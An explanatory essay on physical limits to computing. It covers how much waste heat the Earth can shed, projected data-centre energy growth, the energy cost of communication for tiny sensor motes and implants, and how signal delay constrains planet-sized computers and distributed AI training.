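In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) proposed 10¹⁵ watts as the most heat that human technology could safely release on Earth, and called this estimate "fairly liberal." Nothing sudden happens at that level, but it is a useful figure to test.

10¹⁵ watts spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres is about 2 watts per square metre, or 0.8 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the surface has to warm by a quarter of that percentage, or 0.2 percent, to restore the balance. At 288 kelvins, that is a little over half a degree.

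The true figure would be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps nearly 4 extra watts per square metre, would eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C. If waste heat set off the same feedbacks, 10¹⁵ watts would cause about 1.5 °C of warming, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

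The table shows how much computing that power could run if all of it passed through computers before becoming heat, at the efficiencies given earlier.

| Efficiency | Work done per second on 10¹⁵ watts |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's B200 chip | 9 × 10²⁷ four-bit operations |
| Estimated ceiling for conventional chips | 4.7 × 10³⁰ four-bit operations |
| Landauer limit | 3.5 × 10³⁵ bits erased |

The same power would supply 50 trillion human brains, about 6,000 for every person alive, but it would not sustain Kurzweil's thousandfold growth per decade for long. If all the world's data centres were as efficient as a B200, they would now perform about 5 × 10²³ four-bit operations per second. The figure in the bottom row is less than a trillion times higher, even if erasing one bit counts as an operation. Computing that grew at Kurzweil's rate would reach that limit within 40 years, and further growth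 would require reversible computing or computers off the planet.

Freitas used the limit to work out how many nanorobots, machines about a micrometre across, the Earth could support. He assumed that a working nanorobot gives off about 10⁷ watts per cubic metre of its volume. The planet could then cool 10⁸ cubic metres of them, with a mass of about 10¹¹ kilograms. That is 10 kilograms for each of 10 billion people, or 10¹⁶ robots per person, which together draw 100 kilowatts. The total excludes robots that are switched off.

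The result depends almost entirely on the assumed power density. The swimming robots built in Pennsylvania and Michigan use about 100 nanowatts each, roughly 1/360 of the assumed power per unit volume. Reaching Freitas's limit of 10¹⁵ watts would take 10²² of them, which laid flat would more than cover the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Solar-powered motes would therefore run out of space before they reached the limit, but densely packed machines that run on fuel could reach it in very little space.

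### Local heat

Heating near the machines would be greater than the global average. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that human activity releases a few watts per square metre in suburbs and several hundred in dense city centres. At 200 watts per square metre, a city-centre level, releasing 10¹⁵ watts would take 5 million square kilometres, about half the area of the United States.

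Cities avoid overheating because their heat moves elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe an estimate from 1878 that London's heat, mostly from coal, averaged 12 watts per square metre. If all of it had stayed in the lowest 30 metres of air, the city would have warmed by 1.2 °C every hour and been about 30 °C hotter than the countryside within a day. Wind and rising air carried most of the heat away. How much the rest warms the streets depends on where it enters the air. In computer models, changing where it enters can change the warming by up to a factor of ten.

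Data centres face the same problem on a smaller scale. The IEA expects a rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, to give off as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers. Engineers can remove that heat with liquid cooling and large fans, but these only move it outdoors.

### How soon growth could reach the limit

From their present 55 gigawatts, data centres would have to grow about 18,000-fold to reach 10¹⁵ watts. The time this takes is

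years = ln(final power ÷ starting power) ÷ growth rate

At 15 percent growth a year, the answer is about 65 years if growth compounds continuously, or about 70 if it compounds once a year. The table uses continuous growth, and its last column starts from all human energy use, 2 × 10¹³ watts.

| Growth per year | Data centres reach 10¹⁵ watts | All energy use reaches 10¹⁵ watts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 65 years | 26 years |
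| 3% | 330 years | 130 years |
| 2% | 490 years | 200 years |
| 1% | 980 years | 390 years |

Total world energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1964. If that growth continued on fuels that add heat, energy use would reach 10¹⁵ watts in about two centuries, even without added demand from AI.

Balbi and Lingam estimated how long a planet could stay habitable with its energy use growing at a constant rate. They assumed that nearly all of this energy becomes waste heat and that the planet's albedo stays fixed. They used two thresholds: 6 °C of warming, which some ecological models suggest could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and 42 °C, at which the Earth could begin to lose its water to space. With growth of around 1 percent a year since 1800, dangerous heating arrives within roughly a thousand years. If the calculation starts from today's energy use instead, their formula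 gives about 630 years to reach 6 °C of warming and 840 to reach 42 °C.

The paper compares its simple model with a detailed climate simulation of the year 2100. For industrial regions that release 1.2 watts per square metre, the model's formula gives 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. An error of that size hardly affects the dates, because at 1 percent annual growth the heat released increases by a third in only 29 years.

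In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculated that 15 percent annual growth in human energy use would heat the Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit, in 67 years. But 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data centres, and they applied it to all energy use, including cars, furnaces and home heating. If the growth starts instead from the 55 gigawatts that data centres use, the surface would reach 100 °C in about 106 years.

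Correcting the mistake adds only four decades, because the starting point matters little when growth is this fast. The assumption that anything could grow by 15 percent a year for a century is more doubtful. At the boiling point, people would be releasing about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat, two and a half times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

On the same assumptions, Nachtrieb and Smith calculated that energy demand would take about 60 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The deuterium in the oceans, which holds over twenty million times as much energy as the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium combined, would last nearly 150 years. In a separate simulation, where only AI's demand grows by 15 percent, the deuterium lasts until 2200.

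The deuterium could not run out by that last date, because the Earth could not shed the heat. Just before it ran out, fusion plants would be releasing about 7 × 10²² watts. To radiate that much, the Earth's surface would have to be about 7,000 kelvins, hotter than the surface of the Sun. With fast growth, then, a planet that runs on fusion has far more fuel than it could burn.

### Is heat AI's main bottleneck?

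Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, its main bottleneck in the coming decades will be the Earth's capacity to absorb heat, rather than data or capital. Their first paper gives no figure for that capacity, but *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* estimates that warming the Earth by another 0.3 °C, to 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial temperature, would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Because the Earth currently absorbs 2.19 × 10²² joules more each year than it radiates, the paper calculates that it would reach that temperature in 6.5 years.

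This is a calculation about the greenhouse effect. Zhu and Zhu call the whole imbalance waste heat, but they say that carbon emissions are its main cause and that AI's heat is a minor factor for now. Data centres released about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules in 2025, which is 1/12,500 of the imbalance. By the paper's accounting, removing all of that heat would extend the 6.5 years by about five hours. The carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply data centres is a more serious concern, but clean electricity would deal with it.

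Data centres now face much more ordinary obstacles. The IEA projects that their electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, to 950 terawatt-hours, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Its later World Energy Outlook puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable. Both projections imply growth of about 15 percent a year, and the agency says shortages are preventing faster growth.

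Kauf's (2026) presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging on a timeline that runs to six years. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, partly because developers chose to generate their own power instead of continuing to wait for the grid. But a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses.

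Grid connections may be the clearest example of a limit that people could lift. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. Better equipment on existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects connect in the near term.

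Money is another constraint. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. These companies can no longer pay for data centres out of their own funds, so data centre growth now depends on how much lenders and investors expect AI to earn.

Over the longer term, too, electricity supply would limit growth well before heat does. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. If their consumption grew 15 percent a year, data centres alone would use that much in about 27 years. Their heat would then average 0.006 watts per square metre and warm the planet by about two thousandths of a degree, or three times that if nuclear plants supplied the power. That would require building the equivalent of a second world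 electricity system, and reaching 10¹⁵ watts would require about 300. Exponential growth would eventually make heat the binding limit on Earth, as Zhu and Zhu argue, but decades later than they estimate.

### Can efficiency or slower growth postpone it?

The limit is on heat, not computing, so more efficient chips allow more computing for the same warming. If demand for computing grew by 15 percent a year, closing the 500-fold efficiency gap between Nvidia's B200 and the ceiling for conventional chips would hold power use steady for about 41 years. A further tenfold gain would add about 15 years, or 230 years if demand grew by 1 percent a year.

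People have used efficiency gains to do more computing. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet data centres' total electricity use is still growing. More people use AI, and newer uses such as video and agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. The 15 percent growth rate already includes the effect of better chips and software. If those stopped improving and demand did not slow, power use would grow faster.

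The IEA finds that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules (13 × 10¹⁸ joules) a year by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. This is several times the energy data centres use today, but their use would reach that amount in about 13 years if it grew 15 percent a year.

Reversible computing offers more in the long run, because its users could keep increasing their computation on a fixed 10¹⁵ watts by adding circuits.

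Slower growth is the more dependable way to postpone the limit, since halving the growth rate doubles the time it takes to reach it. Growth is also likely to slow by itself. Nachtrieb and Smith expect rising electricity prices to make AI less profitable and slow its expansion, and they say developers may also run short of high-quality human writing to train on. Growth that slowed to zero below 10¹⁵ watts would never reach the limit.

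People could also offset some of the heat by blocking sunlight. Freitas rejected giant sunshades in orbit because he thought they would devastate plant life without doing much to reduce heat at the surface. That seems too pessimistic for a modest shade. Blocking 0.8 percent of sunlight would offset 10¹⁵ watts on average, although some regions would still end up warmer and others cooler. Balbi and Lingam include shades among the options, along with reflective particles in the air, but note serious engineering, political and ethical objections. Neither would help for long if growth continued. At 15 percent a year, heat output would rise another tenfold in 15 years, and the shade would then have to block 8 percent of the sunlight that crops and solar panels need. Moving the computers into space would avoid that trade-off, as long as their heat stayed there too.

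## How very small machines can exchange data

Communication would limit motes long before their heat mattered to the planet. A mote has very little power, and sending data takes a lot of it. *Smart Dust* estimates that transmitting one bit would use as much energy as about 1,000 eight-bit operations, so it recommends that motes process their readings on board and send only the results.

### The least energy a bit needs

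A receiver picks up random noise along with any signal. In the 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how fast a link can carry data in spite of it. If the noise comes only from heat, the limit is

bits per second = B × log₂(1 + P/(kTB))

where P is the signal power that reaches the receiver, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and kTB is the power of the noise in that band. Spreading the signal over a wider band lowers the energy needed per bit, down to a minimum of kT ln 2. This equals the Landauer limit, but here it refers to energy that has to arrive at a receiver. Narrow bands cost more. Squeezing ten bits per second into each hertz takes about 150 times the minimum.

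Shannon's limit applies to signals that must stand out from thermal noise. Bryant and Machta (2022) point out in *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling* that there is no fundamental minimum energy for moving information. In principle, someone could carry a memory card across a room very slowly using almost no energy.

Most of a signal usually misses the receiver. If a sender radiates equally in all directions, a receiver of area A at distance d catches A/(4πd²) of the energy, so the sender must supply at least

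energy per bit = kT ln 2 × 4πd² ÷ A

For a receiver as large as the top surface of one of the swimming robots, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at a centimetre and 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules at a metre.

Real links use far more energy per bit than Shannon's limit. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that wireless brain implants now in use need 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ joules per bit, and that wires often need about 10⁻¹³. The receiver's circuits use some of the excess. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (Abeywardena and Draper, 2026) notes that receivers account for much of the energy used in digital telecommunications, because they have to decode the signal and correct its errors. Getting close to Shannon's limit requires long error-correcting codes, and a computer with 500 bits of memory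 has little room for them.

### Radio and the size of antennas

A simple antenna works best when it is half a wavelength long. For an antenna 0.3 millimetres long, that means a frequency of

f = c ÷ 2L = (3 × 10⁸) ÷ (6 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10¹¹ hertz

or 500 gigahertz, about 200 times the frequency of Bluetooth. Liquid water absorbs most of such a wave within about a tenth of a millimetre, so a mote in water or flesh could hardly reach past its own surface. Water vapour also absorbs strongly near this frequency, and in humid air the signal would lose most of its power within about a hundred metres. That would not matter to motes a few centimetres apart. Their difficulty would be generating the wave at all, since circuits this fast need far more power than a mote can collect.

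Lower frequencies pass through air and tissue more easily, but a tiny antenna radiates them poorly. At 1 gigahertz the wavelength (λ) is 30 centimetres, a thousand times the antenna's length (L). The standard formula for a short antenna, 20π²(L/λ)², gives a radiation resistance (a measure of how readily the antenna turns current into radio waves) of about 0.0002 ohms. If the metal's own resistance is one ohm, the antenna radiates only about 1/5,000 of the power it receives.

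A limit that the engineer Lan Jen Chu worked out in 1948 implies that even a perfect antenna of this size, with no losses, could use a band only about 30 hertz wide at 1 gigahertz. Adding resistance widens the band but wastes the power. A small antenna also can't produce a narrow beam, because a beam spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the emitter. A laser pointer makes a very narrow beam from a millimetre-wide opening, but by a calculation in *Smart Dust*, a 1-gigahertz radio would need an antenna 100 metres across to match it.

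The energy needed for conventional radio limits data rates even in larger devices. Neuralink's N1 brain implant uses a low-energy form of Bluetooth, which takes about 10⁻⁸ joules per bit. Its 1,024 electrodes produce about 200 million bits per second. Sending all of that would take 2 watts, but Sen and colleagues estimate that an implant of a few cubic centimetres can release only about 70 milliwatts before it warms brain tissue by 1 °C. After a safety margin and the needs of other circuits, about 10 milliwatts remain for the link, enough to send a million bits per second.

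Neuralink held a public contest to compress its implant's recordings 200-fold without losing any information. Later analysis put the limit of lossless compression at less than tenfold, because the recordings contain random noise, which has no pattern to exploit. The implant therefore has to discard some information. Sen and colleagues expect wideband links to do better, as Shannon's formula suggests, and report recent demonstrations at about 100 million bits per second.

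### Reflecting somebody else's signal

A mote can send data by reflecting radio waves instead of generating them. A larger device, the reader, sends out a steady wave, and the mote switches a component in its antenna circuit to change how much it reflects or the timing of the reflected wave, which the reader detects. Shop tags and contactless cards use versions of this method, called backscatter. It saves the mote energy but shortens its range. The wave weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so in open space the power that returns falls as the fourth power of distance.

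In *An asynchronous wireless network for capturing event-driven data from large populations*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) built 78 chips, each 0.3 millimetres square, and read them all at once with a reader operating near 900 megahertz. The reader's coil sat 10 millimetres from the chips, and an extra coil around them strengthened the link. To report an event, a chip sent its own long code of ones and zeros. The codes overlapped in the air, and the reader separated them by comparing the combined signal with each chip's code in turn.

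The 78 chips made no measurable errors. The researchers then imitated a larger network by adding copies of the recorded signals. With 750 simulated chips each reporting 50 events per second, the system got about one event in a thousand wrong, and it could handle up to 2,500 chips if events were rarer. The chips sent test signals rather than real measurements, and the copies can't reproduce every fault that might occur among thousands of separate devices.

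These chips also need a lot of power for their size. A later review from the same group, *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), puts the requirement at about 25 microwatts per chip, over 300 times what a swimming robot collects. Only about a ten-thousandth of the transmitted power reaches a chip, so the reader must transmit about a quarter of a watt, close to the safety limit for people.

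The energy per bit claimed for reflected signals depends heavily on which parts of the system are counted. *A Miniature Batteryless Bioelectronic Implant Using One Magnetoelectric Transducer for Wireless Powering* (2024) describes an implant that sends 17,730 bits per second by reflecting a magnetic field. It reports 0.9 picojoules per bit, but the sending circuit uses 0.45 microwatts, or 25 picojoules per bit at that rate. The whole implant uses 75 microwatts, or about 4,200 picojoules per bit. Only 0.37 percent of the transmitted power reaches the implant, so the equipment outside the body uses about a million picojoules per bit received.

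### Light

Light suits small machines because its wavelength is about a thousandth of a millimetre, so even a speck can emit a narrow beam. Thermal noise hardly matters at such high frequencies, but light arrives in packets called photons, and each carries about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at this wavelength. A receiver that gets one bit from each photon therefore needs about 70 times Shannon's thermal minimum energy per bit. Encoding data in the timing of a flash can reduce the energy per bit, since a flash that may arrive in any of sixteen time slots carries four bits.

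For a laser link, Kahn and colleagues worked out how the data rate depends on the design:

bits per second ∝ (power × receiver area)² ÷ (beam angle × distance)⁴

Doubling the distance cuts the data rate to a sixteenth, and halving the beam angle restores it. A narrow beam can therefore carry data a long way. *Emerging Challenges*, by Kahn, Katz and Pister, describes an inch-sized device with a laser pointer that could send weather readings at 4 bits per second over more than 20 kilometres. The team tested it across San Francisco Bay.

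Optical links must be aimed and need a clear path. A laser also draws about a milliwatt while it is on, so a mote could fire it only in short bursts. The tilting mirror on the early Berkeley motes needs no onboard laser, because it works with two fixed mirrors to reflect light straight back to its source. A similar set of mirrors, lit by a separate 5-milliwatt laser, sent 1,000 bits per second over 150 metres. But a mote that lands at random has about a 10 percent chance of facing the right way, and one under a leaf cannot communicate.

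Tissue scatters light, so optical implants have to sit close to the surface. Cornell University's MOTE, described in *Injectable wireless microdevices*, measures 0.33 by 0.08 by 0.03 millimetres. A red lamp outside the body powers it, and it sends data back as infrared flashes whose timing encodes nerve signals. Such devices typically sit about a millimetre deep, according to the 2026 review by Lee's group.

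Few motes can send data directly to one another. *3D Modular Microrobots* (Lee, Bandari and colleagues, 2024) describes cubes up to a millimetre across that did so under water. Each cube folds up from a flat film that carries solar cells, a chip, light sensors and tiny lamps. One cube's green lamp could send 1 to 1,000 bits per second to another cube less than 4 millimetres away. In one test, a cube held by wires flashed a command that made the other cube start its own program and float to the surface. In full sun a cube collects about 17 microwatts, so if it used all of that to send 1,000 bits per second, each bit would take about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Bluetooth uses no more energy per bit and has a far longer range.

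### Ultrasound

Sound travels through water about 200,000 times more slowly than light travels through space, so its wavelengths are much shorter at the same frequency. A machine 0.3 millimetres long is as long as half a wavelength of sound in water at 2.5 megahertz, a frequency that ordinary circuits handle easily. Soft tissue also absorbs little sound at such frequencies. *Electronics-free passive ultrasonic communication link for deep-tissue sensor implants* (2024) compares these wavelengths, which are a millimetre or less, with the 25-millimetre wavelength of 2-gigahertz radio in the body.

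In *DustNet*, Pinkenburg, Lee and colleagues (2025) used ultrasound to power and read implants smaller than half a cubic millimetre. A transducer outside the body sends pulses, and each implant has a 0.7-millimetre crystal that turns sound into electricity. An implant sends data by changing the current it draws from the crystal, which makes the echo louder or softer. It uses 16 levels of loudness, so each level encodes four bits. Implants take turns sending, and those waiting store energy from the pulses.

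The test implants each sent 50,000 bits per second through 90 millimetres of oil while using 7 microwatts. That is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per bit for the whole device, including the circuits that record nerve signals. The link can carry 400,000 bits per second, shared between up to eight implants. Adding more implants would lower the data rate of each, and raising the frequency to add capacity would increase absorption. Keeping the power steady when an implant shifts or turns is harder than achieving a high data rate, according to *Recent advances in transducers for through-tissue ultrasonic power transfer*.

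Ultrasound is much less useful in air, which quickly absorbs high-pitched sound and picks up very little of a crystal's vibration. It could connect motes in a body or a pond, but not motes on a wall.

### Drifting molecules

Cells send signals by releasing molecules that drift until something detects them. This requires no antenna, but diffusion is slow because a molecule wanders at random. The average time to get a distance x from the start is roughly

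time = x² ÷ 6D

where D is the diffusion constant, about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second for glucose in water.

| Distance | Time for glucose to diffuse |
|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 0.25 milliseconds |
| 1 millimetre | 4 minutes |
| 1 centimetre | 7 hours |
| 1 metre | 8 years |

Sending faster does not help, because successive puffs of molecules blur together. Bryant and Machta found that the energy per bit rises with the square of distance up to about √(D/ω), where ω is 2π times the number of signal cycles per second, and exponentially beyond that. At one cycle per second, the changeover comes at about 10 micrometres, so diffusion works well for sending messages within a cell but not across a room. If a mote signalled at that rate across even a millimetre, blurring would weaken the rise and fall in concentration by a factor of about 10³⁰.

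Laboratory systems avoid the problem by pumping the liquid. Students using the testbed in *A Hands-On Molecular Communication Testbed for Undergraduate Education* (2025) sent up to 0.5 bits per second over 15 centimetres with dyes, and *Evaluation of a Multi-Molecule Molecular Communication Testbed Based on Spectral Sensing* (2024) lists systems that reach about 6 bits per second. The supply of signalling fluid also limits how much data can be sent. *Closed-Loop Long-Term Experimental Molecular Communication System* (2025) reports 10,000 bits per millilitre of fluid, compared with 160 for an earlier system. Even at the higher figure, each bit uses 0.1 cubic millimetres of fluid, about 28 times the volume of a swimming robot.

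The table compares the measured devices. The Bluetooth figure counts only the link's energy, while the others count everything the device does.

| Link | Distance | Bits per second | Joules per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth implant | usually over 10 cm | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Reflected magnetic field | 2 cm | 18,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Light between cubes | under 4 mm | up to 1,000 | about 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
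| Ultrasound echo | 9 cm | 50,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Dye in pumped water | 15 cm | 0.5 | not measured |

### Why most motes need a reader

All but one of these small devices depend on larger equipment nearby, mostly because they have so little energy. The reader supplies the power and the wave that the mote reflects, and it also does the difficult work of detecting the weak reflection. DustNet's transducer sends pulses at 50 volts and detects echoes of a few thousandths of a volt, which an implant running on 7 microwatts could not do.

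The reader also makes up for the mote's crude parts. The clocks on the 78 radio chips drifted by about a tenth of a percent, so the reader had to test several versions of each chip's code, which took a lot of computing but none on the chips themselves.

The swimming robots have the same arrangement. One lamp powers them and another flashes their programs. Each transmission starts with a passcode that can address every robot or only one type. The robots reply by moving in a pattern that a camera can read. They cannot signal one another directly, although Lassiter and colleagues suggest that a central controller could pass messages between them.

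A swarm of this kind is a set of separate terminals around one larger machine. If the lamp goes out, the terminals lose their power and their connection.

### Passing messages along

Motes with their own transmitters could relay messages through their neighbours. If the energy to send a bit grows with the square of distance, sending it in ten equal hops takes a tenth of the energy of sending it the same distance in one. The saving shrinks once the hops are so short that the fixed energy needed to receive and resend a bit exceeds the energy of the signal. Every hop also adds delay, particularly if the next mote is in sleep mode.

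Relaying uses up capacity as well. In 2000 Piyush Gupta and P. R. Kumar analysed a wireless network of n devices that send messages to partners chosen at random. A device that is transmitting drowns out others close to it, so only some fraction can transmit at once. Each message also takes up the time of every device that relays it. Roughly,

bits per second for each device = link rate × fraction transmitting ÷ hops per message

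When n devices are spread over a flat surface, the number of hops a message needs grows as √n. The capacity of the whole network therefore grows no faster than √n, and each device's share falls as 1/√n. In a solid volume, a message needs fewer hops, and each device's share falls more slowly, as 1/∛n.

A later paper, Özgür and Lévêque's *Hierarchical Cooperation Achieves Optimal Capacity Scaling in Ad Hoc Networks*, describes a way around this limit. Nearby devices first share their data and then transmit together, as if they were parts of one large antenna. Another group of devices receives the combined signal and works out the messages together. When this is repeated at larger and larger scales, the network's total capacity can grow almost in proportion to n, so adding devices hardly reduces each one's share.

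This works only if the wavelength is short enough. *Capacity Scaling of Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2010) shows that total capacity can grow no faster than the number of devices, n, or the network's width divided by the wavelength, whichever is smaller. In *Linear Capacity Scaling in Wireless Networks*, Özgür, Lévêque and Tse (2010) found that cooperation beats relaying only when the width divided by the wavelength is larger than √n.

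For n motes evenly spaced on a flat surface, √n is the width of the group divided by the spacing. Cooperation therefore helps only if the wavelength is shorter than the gap between neighbours. At 900 megahertz the wavelength is 33 centimetres, so motes packed more closely than that would gain nothing from cooperating. A million motes a millimetre apart would need a wavelength below a micrometre to get the full benefit, so they would have to use light and keep their waves in step.

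Even ordinary radios might gain less than the theory predicts. *Demystifying the Scaling Laws of Dense Wireless Networks* (2014) argues that proportional growth does not appear in practice, though it reports that an improved version of the scheme begins to outperform relaying at around 10,000 devices. Motes with a few hundred bits of memory could not run that version.

Simpler measures reduce interference more. Narrow beams of light interfere with each other much less than radio signals do, and sending messages only to neighbours avoids the problem entirely.

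### What a dense swarm could carry

Suppose a million motes lie a millimetre apart on a square metre, each with 75 nanowatts of power, like the swimming robots. The Berkeley team estimated that an optical transmitter could send a bit for 10⁻⁹ joules, so each mote would need 10 nanowatts to send ten bits per second. A fast camera with a few million pixels could read all the motes at once, receiving 10 million bits per second in total. This is plenty for temperatures, chemical readings or alarms.

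Sending the same data to every mote is also fairly easy, because one lamp can reach them all. At 1,000 bits per second, the lamp could transmit the billion-parameter language model in 46 days, but the motes don't have enough memory to store it.

Private messages across the swarm would be much slower. Two motes chosen at random are about 500 hops apart. If links carry 1,000 bits per second and a tenth of the motes can transmit at once, each mote could send about 0.2 bits per second. Energy imposes a similar limit, since sending one bit over 500 hops would use about as much energy as one mote collects in seven seconds. If the swarm covered a square kilometre at the same spacing, each mote could send about one bit every 80 minutes. Motes could still work with their neighbours, but a program that needs data from all over the swarm would spend nearly all its time waiting.

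Installing a reader every metre and connecting the readers by cable would remove most of the long relays. The result would be a conventional computer network with very small sensors attached.

Physics would allow far better links. If one photon per bit were enough to reach a neighbour a millimetre away, a mote could send 2 billion bits per second on 75 nanowatts, even with a lamp that shone in all directions. But a message across the square kilometre would still need about 500,000 hops, and relaying other motes' data would leave each mote roughly 4,000 bits per second for its own.

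## Whether scattered machines can think as one

Better links would let scattered machines exchange more data, but no link can carry a signal faster than light. How much the delay matters depends on what a machine could do in the meantime. Sandberg measures this with a ratio:

delay-to-step ratio = distance ÷ (signal speed × time per step)

The number of processing steps that fit into the time a signal takes to cross the machine determines how closely its parts can work together. If about one step fits, each part can use what the others computed a step earlier. If a million fit, a part that needs distant data must wait a million steps or continue without it.

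In a brain, signals travel about 0.1 metres at 100 metres per second, which takes about a millisecond. A nerve cell's cycle takes about as long, so the ratio is about 1. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a range of 0.1 to 10 for the brain, because some nerve signals take much longer than others. For a chip, it gives about 0.3. The table shows the ratio for larger machines, assuming that every computer runs at one gigahertz, or a billion steps per second.

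| Machine | Delay | Time per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.3 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Data centre, across 300 metres of optical fibre | 1.5 microseconds | 1 nanosecond | 1,500 |
| Earth, to the far side | 67 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond | 67 million |
| Swarm around the Sun at the Earth's distance, on average | 11 minutes | 1 nanosecond | 660 billion |
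| Solar system, from the Sun to Neptune | 4.2 hours | 1 nanosecond | 15 trillion |

The figure for the Earth assumes a signal that follows the surface at the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre travels at two-thirds of that speed, so the same trip would take about 100 milliseconds.

The length chosen for a step affects the ratio as much as the distance does. Sandberg put the Internet's ratio at about 3, which makes sense only if a step takes around a tenth of a second. That step length suits a person waiting for a web page, but a gigahertz processor would complete hundreds of millions of steps during the same delay. He also calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could span 30,000 kilometres before delays began to limit it, because a person's mind takes a tenth of a second or more to act as a whole. If the same mind ran a million times faster, it would have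 to fit within 30 metres.

Delay costs nothing when no step has to wait for it. If a program does stop for distant data, then roughly

slowdown = 1 + ratio × share of steps that wait

A program running on gigahertz chips spread across the Earth would take 5 percent longer if just one step in 1.3 billion had to wait.

### A computer the size of a planet

Sandberg described Zeus, a hypothetical diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the largest that could hold itself up against gravity. Its processors sit near the surface. Two random points on the surface of a sphere of radius R are 4R/3 apart on average, compared with 36R/35 for points anywhere inside it. For Zeus, the surface average is 12,000 kilometres, which light takes 40 milliseconds to cross. Each of its switches takes a picosecond to operate, so it could switch 40 billion times while a signal travels that distance.

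Sandberg made the processors 0.3 millimetres wide to keep the ratio at 1 within each one. Each has 99 links to neighbours and one to a distant processor. A few long links are enough to connect any two processors through a short chain of others.

These long links take up over 99.9 percent of Zeus. An average link is 12,000 kilometres long and a tenth of a micrometre wide, so it fills about 120 cubic millimetres. Two processors share each link, which makes 60 cubic millimetres per processor, about 2,200 times the 0.027 cubic millimetres that a processor itself fills. All the computing happens in a layer 1,350 metres thick around a planet-sized ball of wiring.

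Wiring takes up a smaller share of the space in smaller machines, because the links are shorter while the processors stay the same size. On Sandberg's assumptions, wiring and processors would take up equal space in a sphere about 4 kilometres in radius. Wiring would need much more space if every processor had a direct link to every other, because the number of links would then grow with the sixth power of the radius.

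Wiring could take up a larger or smaller share than Sandberg estimated. His links are narrower than a wavelength of visible light, so optical ones would probably have to be thicker. But processors could share long links, as billions of computers share undersea cables, if each could manage with less bandwidth. Sandberg also says 5 × 10³⁷ processors would fit, but his own volumes leave room for only about 5 × 10²⁸, so his total speed is about a billion times too high. This error does not affect the share taken up by wiring.

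Zeus would have very little power for communication, because at the 4 kelvins Sandberg assumed, it could radiate only 10¹⁰ watts of heat, less than a fifth of what the world's data centres use. With the corrected number of processors and his minimum energy of kT per bit, that power would allow about 70 bits per second on each link, unless Zeus recovered most of the energy in its signals.

Sandberg proposes dealing with long delays by building in modules. He argues that the brain already works this way. It needs hundreds of milliseconds to act as a whole, but people can react faster because low-level systems manage most perception and movement by themselves. Slower systems, which span more of the brain, step in when needed. A larger mind could have more of these levels. If each level ran a thousand times slower than the one below, four levels above the processors would be enough to cover Zeus's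 40 billion steps.

The brain is weak evidence for a design on that scale, because its own ratio is close to 1. Sandberg points out that people still feel like one person after losing the main connection between the halves of the brain, although researchers disagree about whether such patients have one mind or two. His argument does show that a large machine doesn't have to wait for its most distant parts at every step. Physics does not establish whether the slow top level could do anything intelligent with the little data that reached it.

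### Why AI training usually happens in one place

Training AI models on distant computers tests the modular idea in practice. During training, a language model predicts pieces of text, and software uses the errors to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Engineers call this list of adjustments the gradient. To speed up training, they copy the model onto many groups of chips, and each group processes a different part of a large batch of text. The groups then average their gradients, so that every copy makes the same adjustments, and start on the next batch.

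A gradient has one number for every parameter, so at every step each group has to send and receive about as much data as the whole model contains. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calculates how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Over home connections that upload 60 million bits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 steps, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

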